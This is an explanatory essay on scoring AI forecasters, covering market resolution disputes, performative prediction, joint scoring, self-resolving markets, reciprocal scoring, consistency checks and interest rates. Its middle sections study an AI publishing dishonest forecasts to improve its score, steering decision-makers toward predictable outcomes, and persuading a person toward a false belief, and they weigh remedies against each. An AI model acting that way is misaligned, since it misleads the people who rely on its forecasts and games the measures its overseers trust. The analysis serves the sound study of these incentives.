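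One Polymarket contract covered whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April 2025. Token holders voted in late March to settle it as Yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until April 30. According to press reports at the time, one large holder cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket said the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but let the result stand and refused refunds. The vote shows how much influence one holder can have, though it doesn't prove that this holder had bet on Yes or intended to cheat.

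An AI that had forecast 5% in March, because it saw no evidence of a signed agreement, would have had a Brier score of 0.90. One that correctly guessed how the token holders would vote would have scored far better.

### Wrong outcomes in the data

A false price damages one benchmark, but a wrong resolution damages the outcome data, which every score relies on. If a platform wrongly reverses a share e of its resolutions at random, an event with a true probability q goes into the record as a Yes with probability

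q + e(1 − 2q)

If the true probability of "yes" is 95% (q = 0.95) and 2% of settlements are reversed (e = 0.02), questions will settle "yes" 93.2% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 95% every time will look slightly overconfident, and its expected Brier score will worsen by about a third, from 0.0475 to 0.0637.

Comparing the AI with the market price removes some of this damage, because a wrong resolution hurts both scores. Some damage remains because traders who expect a bad vote will move the price toward the expected result. An AI that forecast what really happened will then appear to lose to a better-informed market.

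A researcher who uses resolved questions for a backtest also inherits the wrong answers. A model trained on those questions will learn partly to predict how people will resolve questions, rather than what will happen. That may be useful to a trader, but a government seeking advice on minerals policy needs forecasts of the events themselves. Testers can reduce the problem by checking disputed outcomes against other sources and reporting scores with and without the disputed questions.

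A language model used to resolve questions could read the rules and news quickly and would hold no contracts, but a manipulator could try to mislead it with planted web pages. People still disagree about whether this would be safer than a vote.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Traders can also change the event itself, and the market then resolves correctly to an outcome they caused. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models markets whose traders have some power over the outcome, like people who bet on an election and also vote in it. An AI agent that can send emails and spend money could have this power too. If it held contracts that pay out when a petition reaches 100,000 signatures, it could make money by collecting signatures.

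A forecast can itself influence the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted event less likely, as when a warning about an epidemic leads people to take precautions.

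Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a startup will complete a funding round, and investors are more willing to join a round that they expect to succeed. Let p be the published forecast and f(p) the true probability once investors have seen it:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Suppose an AI's forecast affects the event, so that a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.3 + 0.5p. The true chance is then 30% if the AI forecasts 0% and 80% if it forecasts 100%. The only accurate forecast is 60%, the solution to p = 0.3 + 0.5p.

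The Brier score doesn't reward that forecast most. The expected score is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.30 − 0.1p

so every increase in the forecast improves the score (lower is better):

| Published forecast | True chance afterward | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A forecast of 100% gets the best score, even though it is false. Its inaccuracy worsens the AI's score by (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. But it also influences investors, making the event more predictable and lowering the unavoidable part of the score from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Misleading investors therefore improves the AI's score by 0.04 overall.

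The lie is smaller under the logarithmic score, but the best-scoring forecast is still about 82% when the true chance is about 71%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

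How much this matters depends on the AI's influence. If the true chance were f(p) = 0.54 + 0.1p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast would still be 60%, but the best-scoring one would be 61.25%. For Yes/No questions under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most half the slope of f, or five percentage points here. Most forecasts by tournament bots probably influence nobody. A widely used assistant that gives everyone the same forecast of a bank's failure could have much more influence. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions.

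Even an honest forecaster may be able to influence the outcome through its choice of forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a run on a bank. Depositors react to the published forecast in such a way that 10%, 60% or 90% would each be accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank is likely to survive.

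A market price can influence events in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader is small, the price settles near a self-consistent value, which is 60 cents in the startup example. But this influence makes manipulation cheaper for a large trader. Suppose a trader buys Yes contracts, pushing the price steadily from 60 to 70 cents, and it stays there while investors react. The contracts cost 65 cents on average, and the true chance rises to 65%, so the trader breaks even on average before fees. If the price had no effect on investors, the trader would lose an average of 5 cents per contract.

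### Would an AI learn to do this?

An AI does not necessarily learn to influence events, even if doing so would improve its score. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast. In the startup example, a first forecast of 30% makes the true chance 45%, so the model next forecasts 45%. That raises the true chance to 52.5%, and the forecasts keep moving toward 60%. Perdomo and colleagues call such an end point performatively stable and prove that retraining reaches one if, among other conditions, the model's influence is weak enough. This training leads to honesty because it treats the outcomes as fixed and never compares the consequences of different forecasts.

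*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways an AI could come to steer the events it forecasts. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn only from old data and behave differently once it knows it can affect outcomes. Competition could also favor AIs that steer, since a company that tests many influential forecasters and keeps the ones with the best scores could select for steering without anyone noticing.

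So far, these arguments rest on mathematics and simulations. Economists have long recognized that predictions can affect outcomes, but none of these studies observed a deployed AI publishing false forecasts to improve its score.

### Can a better score restore honesty?

A tester can avoid the problem by keeping forecasts secret until the outcome is known, for example by posting only a hash, as Foresight Arena's agents do before their deadline. This doesn't help people who want to act on the forecast before the outcome is known.

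Another approach is to change the scoring rule. For Yes/No questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided that the AI's influence has a known limit. But the penalties become extremely uneven. With the influence in the startup example, keeping the error below about 0.7 percentage points would make the penalty for a small misstatement roughly 360 times as large around 67% as around 50%. A model trained with such a rule might barely learn to forecast events near 50%. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also proposes a class of rules that discourage manipulation, using a model that allows for audits.

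Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest forecasting the outcome under each possible response. Suppose an epidemic will occur unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does whenever the forecast chance of an epidemic is above 50%. Any single forecast will then be wrong, because one above 50% prevents the epidemic and a lower one allows it. A forecast of "100% without distancing and 0% with it" is correct whatever the government does.

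They also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so that forecasters aren't rewarded for making the outcome more predictable. If two independent outcomes, Y₁ and Y₂, occur under the same forecast, the product (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂) has an expected value of (p − f(p))². In the startup example, that is 0 for the honest forecast and 0.04 for a forecast of 100%. A bank with many similar borrowers could use this method, but it wouldn't work for an election, which happens only once.

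### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Conditional forecasts give an AI a new way to steer decisions. Hudson describes an example from Othman and Sandholm in which someone must choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%, and will take whichever the AI rates higher. If the AI is honest, the person takes the better action, and the AI's expected logarithmic score is 0.69, where lower is better. If the AI falsely rates the better action at 20% and honestly rates the other at 25%, the person takes the worse action. The AI's expected score then improves to 0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

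Hudson's remedy is to get forecasts from two AIs and subtract each one's score from the other's. An AI then gains nothing by steering the person toward the more predictable action, because that improves both scores equally. The person also follows the more optimistic forecast for each action. If one AI dishonestly rates the better action at 20% and the other honestly rates it at 50%, the person takes that action. The dishonest AI's expected score is then 0.92 and the honest one's is 0.69. Lower scores are better, so the dishonest AI loses.

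Subtracting one AI's score from the other's also works in the startup example if investors see only the average of the two forecasts. If both AIs say 100%, the true chance is 80% and both have an expected Brier score of 0.20, so neither wins. If one switches to 60%, the average falls to 80% and the true chance to 70%. Its own score worsens to 0.22, but its rival's worsens to 0.30. In this example, 60% is the best choice whatever the rival says. Comparing a single AI with a fixed market price of 60 cents is less effective, because the AI's expected advantage is zero whatever it forecasts and it gains nothing by being honest or by lying.

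Suppose two AIs make forecasts to help a person choose an action, and each is scored by subtracting the other's score from its own. Hudson proves that if both AIs have access to the true probabilities, the person takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that set the forecasters against each other in this way can achieve this. Real AIs don't have access to the true probabilities, and two versions of one model may make the same mistake. Subtracting their scores would then hide the mistake, because neither would score worse than the other.

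The method has worked in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. AIs trained against each other became more accurate about all the actions, and the simulated user made better choices. An AI trained alone learned to steer the user toward predictable results. Later training against another version of itself removed much of that behavior. Hudson has not yet tested the method on real-world forecasts.

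## Judging an AI on questions that may never resolve

Suppose an AI has forecast hundreds of elections, rate decisions and earnings reports about as well as the best human forecasters. A government then asks it how likely a pandemic worse than COVID-19 is before 2060, and how many lives a rejected policy would have saved. The first question will resolve too late to help, and the second never will. The AI's record on questions that people could check may not be enough reason to trust its answers to these.

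That argument assumes that both kinds of question require the same skills, that the AI has equally good evidence about both, and that it answers the same way when its answers won't be scored.

### Does skill carry over?

Forecasting skill doesn't reliably carry over from one kind of question to another, even when both kinds resolve. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task with GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. The trained model scored higher on short horizons, with 56.4 points to 48.9, but GLM-5.3 scored higher on long horizons, with 57.4 to 52.3. Someone who tested them only on short horizons would have picked the wrong model for long ones.

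*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that models' forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and the wording of the prompt. Giving the models news articles helped in some subjects and hurt in others, where the models put too much weight on rumors or recent events. An average score over a tournament hides these differences, so an AI with a good average may still be weak in the subject of a particular question about 2060.

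An error too small to notice on short-range questions can become large over decades. Suppose a peace treaty has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and an AI puts it at 4%. On one-year questions, this error worsens the AI's expected Brier score by only 0.0004, which a seasonal tournament has too few questions to detect. But over 30 years, the true chance of collapse is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, while the AI's yearly figure implies 71%.

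The best evidence about human forecasters comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, some extending to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that resolved first. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so the short-term results didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Better short-term forecasters may still be better at long-term forecasting, because nobody knows the long-term answers yet and 38 questions give only a rough ranking of individuals.

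The tournament also showed that a good overall record can mislead. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did much worse on AI progress, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat simply predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. A forecaster can do well on such questions for years without being able to foresee a break in a trend, and many long-range questions are about such breaks.

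### Evidence and motive

AI forecasters get much of their accuracy from searching the news, but there is little news about 2060, so they would have to rely more on history and general knowledge. There is some encouraging evidence that they can. Yang and colleagues suggest that models beat Kalshi's prices well before resolution because they combine broad background knowledge well when they have little else to go on. But most of those events were sports fixtures, which have thousands of comparable past cases, while there have been only a handful of severe pandemics.

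People forecast less well when accuracy earns them nothing. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked 1,284 online participants about quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They told one group that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100, and another group that the winners would be drawn at random. The second group was significantly less accurate.

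An AI could answer unscored questions differently even though it doesn't need prize money. The date in a question is enough to show that it won't be scored soon, and a model trained only on resolved questions has never had its answers to unresolved ones corrected. To look for this difference, a tester could copy the design of Karger and colleagues' experiment by telling the AI that some questions will never be scored, scoring them anyway, and comparing the results with those on similar questions presented as ones that will be scored. This would detect whether the AI responds to being told that a question won't be scored, but not whether it has a weakness specific to distant events.

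### Testing a few answers at random

Some questions are possible to answer but expensive. Psychologists can repeat an experiment to check its result, but they can't afford to repeat every published experiment. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, set up markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were repeating. The market prices predicted the results well, and better than a survey of the same traders did.

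*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this project with three later ones. The markets were right on 73% of the 103 findings. The surveys contained about as much information as the prices, so asking the researchers may have mattered more than having them trade.

The same approach can cover far more findings than anyone tests. The Replication Markets project, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, asked forecasters about roughly 3,000 claims from the social and behavioral sciences. Researchers would test only a small share of them. If traders can't tell which claims will be tested, they have a reason to be accurate about all of them.

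Suppose an AI makes forecasts on 1,000 questions that are costly to answer. A tester could then pick 50 of them at random and pay for experiments or expert investigations to settle them. If the AI's average Brier score on those 50 is 0.15, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, its average on all 1,000 is probably within about 0.06 of 0.15. The selection has to be random because the AI may do better or worse on the 50 cheapest questions than on the rest.

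This is better evidence than the other substitutes described below, because it uses real outcomes. But it works only where someone could pay to find out the answer to every question, which is impossible today for questions about what happens in 2060.

### Letting a later forecaster replace the outcome

If a question never resolves, a market can pay forecasters according to what a better-informed forecaster says later. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes such a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts and has some evidence of their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. When it closes, it uses the last forecast in place of the outcome.

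Let p₀ be the forecast that a person found on arrival, p the one they replaced it with, and r the last forecast in the market. The payment is

r × ln(p / p₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

This is the improvement in logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability r. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% receives:

| Last forecast | Payment |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | +0.167 |
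| 70% | +0.082 |
| 40% | −0.172 |

Forecasters may try to influence the last one, because agreement on an extreme forecast pays better than agreement on a moderate one. If an earlier forecaster and the last one both say 95%, the payment is 0.495, six times as much as when both say 70%. An earlier forecaster who believes 70% could therefore gain by exaggerating, if the last forecaster would believe them.

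To prevent this, the market pays a flat fee to the last few forecasters, so that several people with evidence of their own come between the last forecaster and anyone whose pay depends on the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that one person's influence on the last forecast shrinks toward zero as the number of people in between grows. With enough of them, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. For example, if the market has a 4% chance of closing after each forecast, it will have 25 forecasters on average. Paying the last five a flat fee leaves an average of about 20 whose pay depends on the last forecast.

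The proof needs strong assumptions. Forecasters must be fully rational, start from the same beliefs and know this about each other. Their evidence must also be independent given the true answer, which is especially unlikely to hold for AI forecasters. Suppose ten copies of a model start at 50% and read the same article, which justifies a forecast of 70%. If each copy treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence, the odds are multiplied by 7/3 ten times and the final forecast is 99.98%. The market would reward nearly all of the copies for moving the forecast toward that figure.

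*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that an ordinary self-resolving market, which pays out at its own final price, would be a bubble because nothing outside the market gives its contracts a value. The paper also describes a 2019 replication market whose organizers paid traders at the final prices because the replications took so long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the results, so their accuracy doesn't show that a self-resolving market works.

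Srinivasan and colleagues' design removes some of the incentives that cause bubbles, but it can't guarantee honest forecasts. If everyone repeats the first forecast, nobody earns anything by improving it, and nobody gains by being the only one to deviate. The researchers consider this outcome less plausible because it pays less than honesty. They had not tested the market on real forecasters, so the case for it is still theoretical.

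### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler version of the same idea. An organizer divides good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and be accurate, the best way to match its median is to try to be accurate too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a natural meeting point for people who can't coordinate.

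Forecasters who are scored on how closely they match each other's answers may not converge on the best estimate. If they were asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all give the first figure that comes up in a Google search, and none of them would then gain by doing better research. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, one participant known to work hard is enough to prevent this, because the others then have to work hard to match that person's answer.

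An experiment with online participants supports scoring people against superforecasters' predictions on short-term questions. One group was not scored, a second was rewarded for matching the real outcomes, and a third could win prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group's typical accuracy was almost the same as the second's and better than the unscored group's. On another measure, which took account of the range of values each person considered plausible, the third group did slightly worse than the second.

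Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on questions that can't resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

They didn't do as well on the one part that anyone could check. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The actual toll was about 379,000 in 2020 and had already reached 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September. Two teams that had never communicated therefore made the same large error. Their policy ranking could still be right, since an error in the total may affect every policy in the same way. Later research also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people had little effect, but it found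 only weak support for the stay-at-home order, which they thought would save the most lives of any single policy.

Reciprocal scoring has another weakness as a test of AI. If the other group is a human panel, an AI scores best by predicting the panel's answer. If it has good reasons to put a risk at 20% but expects the panel to say 5%, it gets a better score by saying 5%. Scoring an AI against a market price has the same flaw. If the other group is made up of copies of the same model, the AI and its copies will agree whether they are right or wrong.

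In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human extinction. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead, but argue that even this could save many lives.

### Catching contradictions

Evaluators can find errors in forecasts without knowing any outcomes, because some sets of probabilities can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. The model must also put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which.

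The size of a contradiction can be measured by how much someone could earn by betting against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this with forecasts of daily share returns. In one case a model gave these probabilities, where a "normal" move means one standard deviation or less:

| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Normal fall | 40.00% |
| Normal rise | 38.33% |
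| Normal move in either direction | 81.67% |

The first two probabilities add up to 78.33%, so the third, 81.67%, is too high. If each probability is the price of a contract that pays $1, a trader can buy the first two contracts for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. If there is a normal move, the trader receives $1 on one of the contracts bought and pays $1 on the contract sold. If there isn't, no contract pays out. Either way, the trader keeps 3.34 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent, or consistent with each other, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

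Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A second model could forecast 90%, 5% and 95%, which add up and offer a trader no certain profit. If the true chances are 40%, 38% and 78%, its first forecast is off by 50 points, while none of the incoherent model's forecasts is off by as much as four points. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

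More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across 15 recent models, Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings by coherence and by Brier score. Coherence also separated the models more clearly. The guaranteed profit from betting against them varied by a factor of about 100, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have affected their accuracy.

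In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that the usefulness of a consistency check depends on which rule it tests. The best check tested whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). Failures on it had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and 0.71 on questions generated from news. The simplest check, which tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on the Metaculus and Manifold questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The study covered a small number of forecasters based on models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

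These correlations may reflect a common cause, since better models are likely to be both more coherent and more accurate. If so, making a model more coherent won't necessarily improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting a model's answers to related questions to make them more coherent. The model did better on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules or on the real outcomes. Training an AI to pass these tests could therefore make them less informative, especially since the easiest way to pass several of them is to answer 50% to every question.

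How a tester asks the questions also matters. For one model, Andrews and Sarkar found that asking about all 14 related events in a single prompt removed nearly all contradictions. Asking about the events separately but adding a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the contradictions significantly worse. A tester should therefore ask each question in a separate session, as different users would, and vary irrelevant details.

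Unlike tournaments, coherence checks work on distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about share returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. Betting against the inconsistencies in the forecasts would have guaranteed a profit of between 0.7% and 0.8% of the amount staked. For the next day's return, the figure was about 0.2% for the one model they studied most closely. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether coherence predicted accuracy several years ahead.

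A system can fail a check and still be good overall. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. In one position it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Such extreme failures were rare, and anyone who judged Leela by its worst contradictions would have badly underestimated it. But they show that a system with an outstanding average record can be completely wrong in a particular case, which is a serious concern when the decision can't be repeated.

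### Predicting what a person will conclude

Another approach uses a person's considered judgment in place of the missing outcome. In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger proposes training two models together. One predicts what a person will believe about a question at the end of the process. The other produces arguments or evidence meant to move the person's belief as far as possible from that prediction.

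Suppose the question is whether a new dam design is safe. The predictor first forecasts that the person will end up 80% confident. The other model points out that a similar dam cracked, and the predictor lowers its forecast to 40%. The other model then finds that the cracked dam used a different kind of concrete, and the forecast rises to 75%. When no further argument changes the forecast, the person states a belief, and training rewards the predictor for having been close to it. In time, the predictor should learn which arguments will come up and forecast 75% immediately.

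The predictor's forecast works like the price of a contract that pays according to the person's final belief, and the second model works like a trader who profits by revealing information that moves the price. A misleading argument should earn the second model little if there is a good reply, because the predictor's forecast will account for the person eventually hearing that reply.

The main objection is that the person may settle on a false belief. If the dam has only a 20% chance of being safe but the best available arguments leave the person 90% confident that it is, the predictor gets a perfect score for saying 90%. This could happen when a false argument takes one sentence and the correct reply takes 50 pages of engineering that the person can't follow. More arguments don't help if the person can't judge them, and the danger is greatest on the questions where people most need an AI's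 help.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. It argues that the method replaces competition to persuade with incentives that favor the truth. That is too optimistic when the final belief is a person's, because one model still earns its reward by changing that person's mind. The method can be tested on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the person doesn't. Success would show that the person can recognize good arguments about those questions, but not necessarily about harder ones.

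### Options that nobody takes

Some questions about a decision can't resolve because people can take only one option. A conditional market deals with this by canceling bets on the options not taken. One contract might pay if unemployment falls after a tax cut, and another if it falls without one. If the government doesn't cut taxes, traders in the first contract get their money back. In a decision market, the government also commits to choosing the option with the higher price.

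Traders have little reason to correct the price of an option that looks bad if their stakes are returned when it isn't chosen. Suppose plan A is priced at a 60% chance of success and plan B at 40%, and a trader knows that B's true chance is 80%. If the trader has only enough money to push B up to 50%, the government will choose A and return the trader's stake. The trader gains nothing from the knowledge, so the price of B stays too low.

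Srinivasan and colleagues note that decision markets have to give every option some chance of being chosen. A government choosing between two options could follow the prices 90% of the time and take the other option the remaining 10%, with payments on that option multiplied by ten. The expected reward for an accurate forecast is then the same as if the government were certain to take it. But the government must be willing to take the option with the worse forecast one time in ten, which may be acceptable when it is choosing the wording of a tax letter but not when it is deciding whether to go to war.

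A conditional price also doesn't measure the effect of a decision. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when a pandemic is severe. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and a mandate cuts deaths by 10% in both:

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths with a mandate | 270,000 | 90,000 |
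| Deaths without one | 300,000 | 100,000 |

If there is a mandate, the wave is probably severe, so traders should expect 0.8 × 270,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 234,000 deaths. If there isn't, they should expect 140,000. Both prices would be correct, but someone who compared them would conclude that the mandate causes 94,000 deaths, when on average it prevents 20,000.

An AI could forecast conditional questions like these accurately and still give bad advice if someone read the difference between its forecasts as the effect of a policy. Karger and colleagues instead asked their teams to assume that the government would impose each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This is the right question for a policymaker, but it can't be resolved even if the government adopts the policy, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Only a randomized trial would show the average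 effect.

### What interest rates suggest about the distant future

Markets also price some very long-term expectations without a contract on a particular event. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates provide a check on claims that AI will soon transform the economy.

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. Either expectation should raise interest rates now. In the standard economic model, the real rate is roughly

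r = i + γg + h

Here i is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If i is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the chance of extinction is zero, the rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate becomes 11%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 5%, the rate is 8%.

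In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or bond traders were badly underestimating it. An AI that gives transformative AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years therefore disagrees with bond traders as well as other forecasters, and has to explain what they are missing.

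Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will be worth less to people in the future, so they should save less. But if it means new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, an extra dollar could be worth more in the future than it is today. People might then save more, which would push interest rates down.

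*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that competition for wealth raises interest rates. In its model, people who are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control a larger share of its labor. That makes capital more valuable to own than its ordinary returns suggest, so lenders demand more interest. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for wealth. If the model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence against an early arrival.

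Traders who expect transformative AI can bet on higher interest rates and profit before it arrives, as soon as enough other investors come to agree with them. That makes long-term rates a more serious check than a market whose traders are paid only in 2060. But those traders could still lose money for years first, and rates also move with government borrowing, central bank policy and the age of the population, so a rise of half a percentage point could have any of these causes. Interest rates can therefore cast doubt on an AI that is almost certain of explosive growth within a few years, but they can't show whether a forecast of 5% is better than one of 15%.
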